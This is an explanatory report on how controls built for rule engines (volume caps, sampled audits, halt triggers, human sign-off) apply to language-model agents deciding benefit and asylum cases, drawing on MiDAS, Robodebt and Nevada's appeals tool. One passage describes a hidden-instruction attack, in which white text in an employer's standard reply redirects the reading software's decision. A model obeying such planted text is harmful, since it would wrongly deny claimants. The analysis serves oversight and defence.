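# Do volume caps, audits and halt triggers built for rule engines work for language-model agents in public agencies?

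## Rule engines, language-model agents and the controls that limit mass error

Public agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as benefit claims, appeals, permits and penalties. Casework means establishing the facts of each case and deciding it. For decades agencies have used rule engines for parts of this work. A rule engine is software that decides cases by applying written conditions, so the same recorded facts always give the same result. Since 2024 some agencies have also begun to use language-model agents. In such an agent, a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) reads a case, plans steps and uses tools such as databases, forms or email.

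A caseworker who misreads the law harms only the people whose cases they handle, but a wrong condition in a rule engine can, in a single night, harm everyone who meets it. Agencies can limit the damage by capping the number of decisions, auditing a sample of them, and setting in advance the conditions under which the software stops. These controls suit a system that always gives the same output for the same input. A language-model agent may not do that, so how well each control still protects people depends on how the system must behave for that control to work.

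### One claim, handled twice

An American unemployment claim depends mainly on whether the claimant earned enough during the period that counts and lost the job through no fault of their own. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a claim is decided. The employer is told of the claim and can dispute it. If the employer's account differs from the claimant's, an adjudicator has to ask one or both for more facts, which can take weeks. Either side can appeal the result to an administrative law judge. Some people who quit still qualify, such as those who left to attend certain kinds of training.

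For example, a warehouse worker who quit for that reason might enter "quit" on her form as the reason for leaving and explain the course in an attached letter. Her employer's reply might mention only a resignation.

A rule engine does not read the letter. It looks up her wages in the state's records, compares the total with the minimum, and checks the code for why she left. If the code is for quitting, the engine checks whether the record shows an approved course. If someone has filled in that field, the engine calculates the weekly payment. If the field is empty, it issues a denial or sends the file to a member of staff, depending on how the agency wrote the rules. Real engines have far more branches, since Ho and colleagues put the number of separate requirements for unemployment eligibility at 3,600, but every branch works the same way. The same file run next year under the same rules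 will produce the same answer.

A language-model agent can start from the letter, using written instructions, relevant guidance and tools that the agency has given it. It reads the claim, the letter and the employer's reply, and plans to confirm the wages and the course. It queries the wage database, then searches the list of approved courses and finds one with nearly the same name. It may email the college, ask the claimant for proof of enrolment, or accept the near match. It then writes a recommended decision with reasons and passes it to an official or, if the agency allows, enters it in the case system. The outcome on the course depends on how the model processes the text, not on a fixed condition, so it can change with the wording of the letter. It can also change by chance, because the software usually draws each next word from a weighted set of candidates.

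The language-model agent may well handle this claimant's case better. If the agency wrote the rule engine to deny claims with an empty field, the engine would refuse her and everyone else who left the field blank and explained a course in a letter. But that mistake is easy to trace once somebody looks, because the engine makes it every time.

### Blast radius and circuit breakers

Software engineers use *blast radius* for the share of a system, or of its users, that one failure affects. They expect some failures despite their efforts, so they try to keep each one small, for example by releasing a new version to a few users first. In casework, the term means how many people a fault harms, and how badly, before someone finds and stops it.

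In software, a *circuit breaker* is code that sits between a program and another program it depends on. It counts failed requests. When the count passes a limit, the breaker opens, and further requests fail immediately instead of piling up. After a pause, it lets a trial request through, and if that succeeds, normal traffic resumes.

The idea works less well in casework, where errors are harder to detect. A failed software request usually returns an error or nothing, and code can count both. A wrong benefit decision looks just like a right one until a person reads the file or the claimant appeals. The detection lag, the time between the first wrong decision and someone acting on it, can therefore run to years.

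A volume cap limits how many decisions or actions a system may take in a given time. For example, an agency might let its software send no more than 500 debt notices a week, so that a fault that takes four weeks to discover would affect at most 2,000 people.

A sampled audit checks some of an agency's decided cases to estimate how many of all its decisions are wrong. The US Department of Labor audits every state this way. According to Ho and colleagues, each quarter the department randomly selects 60 to 100 of a state's eligibility determinations and scores each out of 100, taking off points for poor fact-finding, misapplied law or thin written reasons. A determination fails if it scores below 95, and the department treats a state as acceptable if 75% pass. Between 2010 and 2019, states reached that level only 52% of the time. Falling short usually leads to a corrective action plan.

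A halt trigger pauses the system as soon as a preset condition is met. For example, an agency could stop all notices if judges overturn more than half of the appealed decisions in any month. It is casework's closest equivalent to a circuit breaker, but it can't act until the data it depends on arrives, which in this example is the appeal rulings.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find and punish benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the system in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). The software compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had declared, flagged any mismatch and generated a questionnaire. Claimants who did not answer in time (10 days online, 14 on paper) were found by default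 to have knowingly misled the agency. Some who did answer were also found to have committed fraud, because certain multiple-choice options led to that finding even when the claimant indicated that any false statement was unintentional. The program could not establish intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

The claimant then received a bill for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS moved to intercept tax refunds, and the agency then took money from wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, last drew benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account ten months later, and she did not answer it. In May 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

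Most accounts put the error rate of Michigan's unemployment fraud findings at 93%. That figure comes from a partial review, which found that 20,965 of 22,427 findings were wrong, as Michigan Building Trades reported in *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The completed review found a lower error rate. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported reversing 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator. Together, that is roughly 44,000 wrong findings.

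In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. The fault was inferring intent from a discrepancy. This is a clear case of a shared error, one fault that makes many cases go wrong in the same way. Staff could decide cases from the same "logic trees" as the software, which may be why the investigators' findings held up only moderately better.

The agency began refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 claimants. Many of them had lost homes to foreclosure or had their wages seized, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

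A sampled audit would have done the most to limit this. Federal auditors sample at least 60 cases from every state, and at an error rate of 85%, a random 60 fraud findings would include about 51 wrong ones. The agency would have had to sample the fraud findings themselves, whereas the federal audit samples eligibility determinations in general. Its staff found the problem only in the summer of 2015, when they pulled back thousands of cases awaiting a hearing. *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (FOX 17, 2015) reported that 8% of the first 7,328 were affirmed. People who appeal probably have better cases than people who do not, so 8% is a low estimate for all the findings. The agency made about 3,000 fraud findings a month on average, so an audit at the end of the first quarter could have led it to stop the software after about 9,000 findings, instead of the eventual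 total of nearly 68,000.

A halt trigger tied to appeals might also have helped, though appeals take time to build up. A state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016) showed that the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, four months before the agency switched off automatic fraud findings.

### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, the government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits and correctly reported no income, would have an average of A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. Comparing that average with the zero income they had reported would wrongly show that they had been overpaid.

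During the class action, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion of these debts against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000. RNZ (2025) reported that a government inquiry had found that the scheme caused multiple suicides. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, and The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

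Here the missing control was a volume cap. Glenn (2017), writing as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, reports that data matching under the older manual process found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff had time to investigate the 20,000 that looked most serious. For 2016–17 the department expected to carry out 783,000 reviews. Limited staff time had acted as an unintended cap, and automation removed it. At 20,000 a year, the scheme would have completed fewer than 90,000 reviews in its lifetime. The averaged debts would still have been unlawful, but about a fifth as many people would have been harmed.

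The department introduced the new method in stages. From July 2015 officers applied it by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, and in July 2016 the department ran the automated version on 1,000 cases before its full release that September. Neither step led the department to drop averaging.

Rule-based systems still make errors of this kind. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (July 2026) reported in *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* that Michigan's system for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, had wrongly denied disabled people coverage or given them more limited coverage. The state and Deloitte, the contractor, both deny any systemic fault.

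### What the controls assume

Caps, audits and triggers were all within reach in Michigan and Australia, and would have worked there because of four things that hold, more or less, for any rule engine:

1. The same facts give the same result.
2. A fault belongs to a rule, so the agency can list the affected cases.
3. An auditor can check a decision against the rule.
4. The system changes only when the agency changes it.

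An auditor can measure an error rate from a random sample whether or not a system treats like cases alike. If it does, the auditor can also infer from one bad file that similar files are wrong. Stewart (2026) argues more generally in *Beyond Explanation* that algorithms decide identically across thousands of cases and so leave patterns that people can verify, unlike individual human decisions. Trial runs also depend on this consistency, since the first 1,000 cases are a guide to the next 100,000 only if the system keeps treating like cases alike. A language-model agent may treat the same file differently on another run, so testing a file once shows only what happened that time.

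Because a rule engine's faults are usually in its rules, agencies can also trace a fault to the people it harmed. Australia could identify the 433,000 people affected by Robodebt, and had refunded A$707.9 million by the time of the 2021 settlement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of one batch of 6,872 reversals to averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, the same kind of calculation Robodebt used. Some faults were not in the rules, however. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* described records that pointed to a major fault in importing data, which meant MiDAS often flagged people on incomplete information. Reading the logic trees would not have revealed this. A language-model agent's errors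 are much harder to trace. If it wrongly accepts a near match on the name of a training course, there is no "near match" rule in its code that the agency could use to find other files with the same error.

Auditors can quickly check a rule engine's decision against its rule, but a decision can pass that check and still be unlawful. Glenn examined the business rules behind Robodebt in 2017 and was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department held. The engine was applying its rule correctly, but the rule was unlawful, as the government conceded before the 2021 judgment. Auditors can't run even this check on a language-model agent, because the reasons it writes are further output from the same model and may not match whatever produced the result. They have to decide the case afresh under the statute and then compare the results. That takes far longer per file, but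 this kind of audit would have caught income averaging.

A contractor wrote the code for MiDAS, but an agency witness in the Cahoo case testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. An audit of those trees stayed valid until the agency edited one or the data feeding them changed. An agency that rents a language model from the company that trained it has less control over changes. The supplier may replace or retire a version on its own timetable, and new guidance documents or tools can alter an agent's decisions even if the model stays the same. Unless the contract fixes the version, an audit may be out of date within a month.

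## What agencies have given to language models since 2024, and who signs off

Agencies mostly use language models to help staff with casework. The models answer questions about policy, summarise files and draft decisions, and in a few places they fill in forms or process applications. Almost all these agencies keep human sign-off, meaning an official must approve each output before it takes effect. No agency appears to have said publicly that it lets a language model decide individual cases with nobody checking, though an American energy-aid programme comes close.

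How far a model's mistakes spread therefore depends mainly on the officials who review its work. They can review a limited number of cases a week, and they will notice only some of the errors.

### Answering questions and summarising files

The lightest use is a chatbot for staff. In May 2026 the civic technology nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced the SNAP Policy Navigator, a chatbot for caseworkers in SNAP, the US food-aid programme often called food stamps. According to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026), caseworkers can ask, for example, how a change in income affects a client's benefits. The tool replies in plain language, cites its sources and suggests next steps, but the caseworker decides eligibility. The partners also plan tools that review eligibility documents and draft messages to recipients.

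Nava, a company that builds software for government programmes, had developed five caseworker tools by December 2025. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports that only the chatbot, which explains programme rules, had finished its pilot. Nava was still piloting three others, which suggest local services, fill in applications and check documents, and had built a trial version of a fifth, which summarises calls. The chatbot pilot ran for 14 weeks and included 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot. These users sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, so a faulty answer would not reach many clients.

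Michigan's health department uses an AI case reader, which runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, to check SNAP cases line by line before the state pays benefits. Staff could check only a small number by hand, and the department's chief operating officer told legislators that the tool would scan every case. According to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the tool flags discrepancies and eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. A 2025 federal law requires states to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits according to their payment error rate, which excludes wrongful rejections. Michigan therefore has a financial reason to look for incorrect payments, but not for wrongful rejections.

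In Britain, the Home Office uses two asylum tools that run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in claimants' home countries. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that, in pilots run between May and December 2024, decision-makers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average (32%), and the search tool saved 37 minutes a case.

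Specialists read every summary before the pilot used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Only 26 users of the remaining summaries answered the survey, and 23% of them (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries. A sample of finished decisions showed similar quality with and without summaries. This offers limited reassurance because the decision-makers never saw the rejected summaries, so the pilot could not show how many decision-makers would have noticed that something was missing.

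The live tool may not have that filter. Shortly before it went into operation on 27 April 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. In the written answer, *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris cited routine quality checks, a planned feedback channel like the search tool's inbox, and the rule that decision-makers must read all the evidence. Norris did not mention checking each summary before use. At the pilot's rate, about one summary in eleven would be faulty.

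Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers do not have to compare the summary with the transcript, and that applicants cannot see or correct the summary. They also argue that sign-off comes too late, because the summary has already shaped what the caseworker notices. The rule that caseworkers read all the evidence answers much of this if they follow it. Some pilot users described the summary as a refresher, so part of the 23 minutes saved may come from not having to reread a transcript they already knew. But if the saving comes from skimming the transcript the first time, the rule is having little effect. The pilot summaries also gave no references to the transcript, which made them slower to check.

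Some omissions may be hard to spot because they concern judgement rather than plain facts. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested language tools on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The tools could follow a family's progress against set goals, but they missed developments that took social-work training to recognise.

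### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada has given a language model a larger part of the decision. When someone there appeals an unemployment ruling, an official called a referee holds a hearing and writes a decision. The state's employment department began working with Google in September 2023 on a tool to write the first draft. In August 2024 state officials approved a $1 million contract, and the total price later reached $2.6 million.

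Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that the model reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, looks up material in a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and recommends that the referee approve, deny or modify the claim. The referee signs the decision if they agree with it and revises it if they don't, in which case the department investigates the discrepancy.

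The contract required 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. When the department tested the tool on old appeals, the results were worse than it had hoped. The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* that the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to take in all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said that it had fixed both problems but that the work was taking "a lot longer than we thought". By March 2026 the department was preparing to start using the tool within weeks. It wanted accuracy slightly above 90%, but a tool that only just met the contract would still give referees ten wrong drafts in every hundred.

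Officials have given very different figures for how long the referee needs to review the AI's draft. In May 2025 the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said that the AI took two minutes and the referee another three to five. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* reported that this made the process four times faster, and described the tool as if referees were already using it. By March 2026 the department's figures were five minutes for the draft and 10 to 30 minutes for the review, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without AI.

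On the later figures, a case takes 15 to 35 minutes with the tool, which is slower than writing a simple decision by hand but much faster than writing a complicated one. Nearly all the time saved would therefore come from long cases, which also have the most documents the model could miss. Even those savings are uncertain until Nevada measures them. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report a Colorado trial in which AI help made unemployment staff neither faster nor better than unaided colleagues.

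The backlog that prompted the project had mostly cleared before the tool was ready, falling from more than 40,000 appeals in 2023 to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024. Referees should therefore be under less pressure to hurry than during the pandemic. But Stanfield also wants the tool ready for the next emergency, when that pressure would return. In 2020, Nevada's weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000.

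Unlike most reviewers, Nevada's referees were at the hearing, so they may notice an invented statement that someone with only the file would miss. If they don't, the claimant may be unable to get it corrected. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent pointed out that claimants also cannot opt out of the tool.

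The department does not appear to have published results since the rollout. The most useful figure would be how often referees change a draft, which the department should have because its procedure calls for an investigation each time they do. A change rate well below the error rate in testing would suggest that referees were missing mistakes. In 2024 the department planned for a governance committee to meet quarterly once the tool was live, so a problem that began just after one meeting could continue for three months before the committee discussed it.

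### Agents that fill in forms and process applications

Riverside County in California is developing an agent that fills in application forms for caseworkers. A caseworker gives it a client's name and the form's web address. The agent searches the county's case management system and other databases, completes the fields it can, and lists any it could not. According to Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’*, the caseworker then reviews the form and submits it. Many of the forms also have a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps software out, so a person has to be there anyway.

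The closest thing to a system that decides cases is an agent that Promise, a company that works on government benefits, built for programmes that help low-income households pay for heat and electricity. Rachapudi and Knospe, who work at Promise, describe it in *Inside the AI agent that gets benefits to people faster*. The agent reads income documents, applies the programme's rules and produces a determination in under two minutes, while a human reviewer takes 5 to 10 minutes even on a simple case. Staff fully review complex and borderline cases. For the rest, they check the agent's results instead of working through the application themselves.

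In its first month the agent handled nearly 14,000 applicants, who would have taken reviewers roughly 1,200 to 2,300 hours at the old pace. Rachapudi and Knospe mention "human reviewer validation" of the simple cases but do not say how long it takes. This is ordinary sign-off if somebody reads the documents behind each case, but if staff only glance at a list of approvals, the agent is in effect deciding those cases.

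Promise says the agent's precision is above 96%, compared with about 90% for human reviewers. Precision normally means the share of approvals that were correct. High precision helps the programme's budget, but it doesn't measure how many eligible households the agent failed to approve.

CHAI (2026) proposes a similar division of cases in a guide to using AI to review whether people on Medicaid still qualify. It would keep human oversight for complex or borderline cases, which means the software must also decide which cases are simple. An agent that misreads a payslip without flagging the reading as uncertain would put the case in the simple group, which staff check least.

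Florida lawmakers have included in the 2027 budget an AI system that checks SNAP eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). The federal agency that runs SNAP encourages states to automate, but Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits* notes that states have no specific guidance on what role agents should have.

Outside casework, language models may already have contributed to decisions that affect many people at once. Former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, testified that they used ChatGPT when cutting government programmes, according to another opinion piece in The Nevada Independent.

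### Sign-off as a volume cap

Human sign-off limits volume even when nobody intends it to. An official who has 30 hours a week for reviewing and spends 30 minutes on each draft can approve at most 60 drafts a week, however fast the model writes them. Staff time limited the number of debt reviews in Australia in the same way until Robodebt automated them.

This cap rises whenever people review faster, and agencies seldom write down a minimum review time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to estimate the effect by treating checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find it. Reviewers therefore find fewer errors in each further minute of checking.

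The table applies this formula to one official who has 30 hours a week to review drafts. The assumed error rate is one draft in ten, the most that Nevada's contract allows, and κ is set at five minutes, as in Lijo's worked example.

| Minutes per draft | Drafts approved per week | Share of errors missed | Wrong decisions released per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0.2% | almost none |
| 10 | 180 | 14% | 2.4 |
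| 4 | 450 | 45% | 20 |

An official who spends four minutes on each draft instead of ten can approve two and a half times as many, but will release about eight times as many wrong decisions, because there are more cases and each is checked less well. A written cap of 180 drafts a week would limit wrong decisions to about eight a week, even if the official rushed every check.

The figures are only illustrative. A missing document can take far longer to find than a wrong citation, and in Nevada the hearings also limit how many appeals a referee can finish. But the four-minute row is close to what Stanfield described in 2025, and the other two rows match the ends of the range the department gave a year later.

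A more accurate language model may not solve this. Lijo considers a reviewer who knows the true error rate and weighs checking time against the consequences of letting an error through. As drafts improve, this reviewer spends less time on each, and the share of decisions that go out wrong stays the same until drafts are so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, an error takes 10 minutes to fix if the reviewer catches it and 600 minutes if not. Reducing the share of faulty drafts from 10% to 2% would cut checking time from about 12 minutes per draft to about 4, and roughly 0.85% of decisions would go out wrong in both cases. If the agency has a backlog and uses the spare time to work through it, it will issue about three times as many wrong decisions a week.

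Real reviewers probably check less than this, because they do not lose the 600 minutes themselves. The claimant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal.

### How often reviewers catch a model's mistakes

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on caseworkers. In it, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. Language models generated the suggestions, and the researchers chose in advance which right and wrong ones to show, to set the chatbot's accuracy between 53% and 100%.

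Suggestions from the least accurate chatbots raised caseworkers' average score from 49% to 57%, and those from the most accurate raised it to 76%. An agency that compared only these averages would conclude that its staff were using the tool well.

The results look much worse for the wrong suggestions alone. On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those working alone got 38% right and those who saw the wrong suggestion got 18.5%. On the easy questions accuracy fell from 75% to 30%, so many people gave up an answer that they would have got right by themselves. (Only four of these questions were easy, so the exact size of that fall is uncertain.)

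The caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and the chatbot's quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it. They also rejected good advice, scoring only 65% on the hard questions even when the chatbot was always right. A reviewer can therefore turn a correct draft into a wrong decision, as well as fix a wrong draft.

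Government reviewers may do better than the participants, who worked for nonprofits that deal with many programmes and had to answer deliberately hard questions without looking anything up. A Nevada referee has heard the witnesses and can look up the statute. Still, sign-off can only catch errors that the official would recognise, and staff who need a chatbot to explain a rule will find it hard to notice when the explanation is wrong.

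Citations are the usual remedy, and both the SNAP Policy Navigator and Nava's chatbot provide them. Evidence from medicine suggests that citations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a trial in which 46 physicians answered case questions with and without a language model. When a physician's own answer was right and the model's advice was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians did so 92% of the time when the wrong advice had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one. Cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, so the citation may not explain the whole gap. But if a citation reassures people who don't open it, a tool that always cites its sources could make wrong answers harder to catch.

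The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In Nevada, a referee who agrees with the draft only has to sign it, while one who disagrees has to revise it and set off an investigation. The department could make the effort more equal by having referees record an outcome before they open the draft.

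AI reviewers can also check too little when they expect a draft to be right. Lijo tested AI reviewers on short briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When Lijo gave the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. Given a tenth of that rate instead, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. Human reviewers may also check less after a few hundred good drafts, since each one gives them more reason to expect the next to be right.

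### Whether agencies will keep sign-off

Careful review takes staff, and some officials doubt that governments can keep paying for it. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Rojas wants agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, who favours human involvement. Phogat compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, in that whoever hands it over is still responsible for what happens. Sewell has a similar view in Nevada, where the department wants humans to review everything.

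Rojas was talking about IT systems, not benefit decisions, which in SNAP belong to the states. But casework has the same staffing problem, and Rojas is right that careful review does not scale. Phogat's principle establishes who is to blame, but an official with four minutes per file can satisfy it while missing nearly half the errors. Rojas's alternative, minimal privileges, only stops an agent from doing things outside its job. An agent assigned to assess claims can still refuse an eligible person while staying within its privileges.

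Few rules would require an agency to have an official sign off on a model's output. Under Biden-era federal guidance, a tool like Nevada's would have been presumed to affect people's rights, which would have triggered notice and appeal requirements, but the Trump administration rolled that guidance back in January 2025. The White House budget office replaced it that April with memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, federal agencies must ensure human oversight of high-impact AI, but an official does not have to approve each output. It also does not cover tools that states run for themselves.

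The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or help examine asylum claims as high-risk, and it requires that people can oversee, override and stop them. Those people must also know about the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744. The duties will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Even then, an agency could comply without approving each output individually.

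New York comes closer to requiring sign-off. *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 402*, as first enacted in 2024, barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance without "continued and operational meaningful human review". The New York State Senate's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* defined such systems to include software that only supports a human decision, which would cover a drafting tool like Nevada's. The legislature amended the law in February 2025, but the law still requires continued operational human review, according to the teachers' union NYSUT (2025).

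As enacted, the act also barred agencies from using automated systems to displace employees or take over their duties, a restriction the Manhattan Institute criticizes in *New York's LOADinG Act*. This also helps claimants, because an agency that cannot cut its staff is more likely to have enough people to review the software's work. But the human-review clause does not limit how many outputs an employee may approve in a day.

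## How a language model's errors are spread across cases

Language models make both scattered errors, which appear in some cases but not in similar ones, and shared errors, which come from a common fault. If all the errors were small and scattered, an agency that replaced a rule engine with a language model would have little reason to fear another Robodebt and could plan for a steady rate of mistakes. But shared errors can be harder to spot than a rule engine's, because one fault may raise the chance of a mistake in thousands of files without causing a mistake in all of them.

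### Why like cases come out differently

The warehouse worker who left for a training course could win her claim on one run of an agent and lose it on the next, because a chance word choice early in its reasoning, such as saying she "resigned", can steer the rest. The order of the documents can matter as well as their wording, because models sometimes give less weight to a page in the middle of a long file than to one at either end.

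Agents add further sources of random variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists vague task descriptions, tool errors and delays in the systems an agent queries. If the search of approved courses times out, for example, the agent may wrongly conclude that the course is not on the list. Some variation remains even with the random draw switched off, because tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which of two nearly equal options the model picks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats such effects as one problem of consistency, and argues that greater capability does not automatically make a system more reliable.

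In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote 544 prompts in families of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The top scorer was GPT-6.2 Astra at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

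Much of that fall comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who is right 97% of the time, with each try independent, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Casework has the same structure, because a correct decision on the warehouse worker's claim needs the right wages, the right reason for leaving and the right course. The top models succeeded on every family when given several tries, so they were capable of each one but inconsistent.

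The exam's error rates do not apply to casework. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam contains more questions that models tend to get wrong than an ordinary case file does. But 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, which casework also requires because many claimants send photographs of payslips.

### Faults that reach many cases

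A model that misreads a law can repeat the misreading wherever the law applies. Nevada's appeals tool sometimes cited the wrong state law in testing, and New York City's public chatbot for business owners did worse. When journalists tested the chatbot in 2024, it suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told users that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that readers kept getting wrong answers after the journalists' story appeared, and that the new mayor would end the project.

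An agency can also introduce a shared error through the prompt, the instructions it writes for the model. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at DOGE, built a tool to pick which of the Department of Veterans Affairs' about 90,000 contracts to cancel. He told ProPublica that he finished the first version on his second day. His code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, roughly 2,500 words, which left out the later pages of every long contract. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts for cutting.

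These were contracts, but a benefits agent with the same limit would miss whatever came at the end of a long file. Short files would be unaffected. Someone who read only a few decisions could easily think the mistakes were random, although one line of code had caused them all.

Bias against a group is even harder to see in a single file. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London authority, made a version of each with the gender swapped, and had language models summarise both. Summaries by Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference on any measure. A social worker reading one of Gemma's summaries might find nothing false in it, because the bias appears only when somebody compares the two versions. An agency could therefore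 introduce or remove such a bias just by changing models.

Hidden instructions are a shared fault that somebody may plant on purpose. A language model receives its instructions and the case documents as one stream of text, so a sentence inside a document can work as an instruction. If a claimant hides such a sentence in a letter, perhaps in white type on a white page, it affects one claim, but a sentence hidden in a standard document is more dangerous because it can affect many. For example, a payroll company could add a hidden line to its standard reply to unemployment claims, telling any software that reads it to treat the departure as voluntary. Every claim with that reply on file would then be at risk. Some employers would have a motive, since American employers usually pay more unemployment tax when former staff claim. Once an agency has found the line, though, it can search for the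 standard reply and list the affected cases about as easily as it could with a faulty rule.

### What a small correlation does to the total

The number of wrong cases in a batch depends on the average error rate and on how far errors go together. Statisticians measure the spread of that number with its variance:

Variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

*N* is the number of cases, *p* is the chance that a given case is wrong, and *r* is the correlation between errors in two cases. *r* is 0 if knowing that one case is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is, and 1 if all the cases are right or wrong together. The first part, *Np*(1 − *p*), is the sum of the individual cases' variances. The bracket accounts for correlation between pairs, since each case can be paired with *N* − 1 others. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the typical distance between the actual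 and expected numbers of errors.

In 10,000 cases with an error rate of 4%, the expected number of wrong decisions is 400 however correlated the errors are, but the spread around 400 depends heavily on that correlation.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that a second case is wrong if the first is | Standard deviation of the number of wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 20 |
| 0.001 | 4.1% | 65 |
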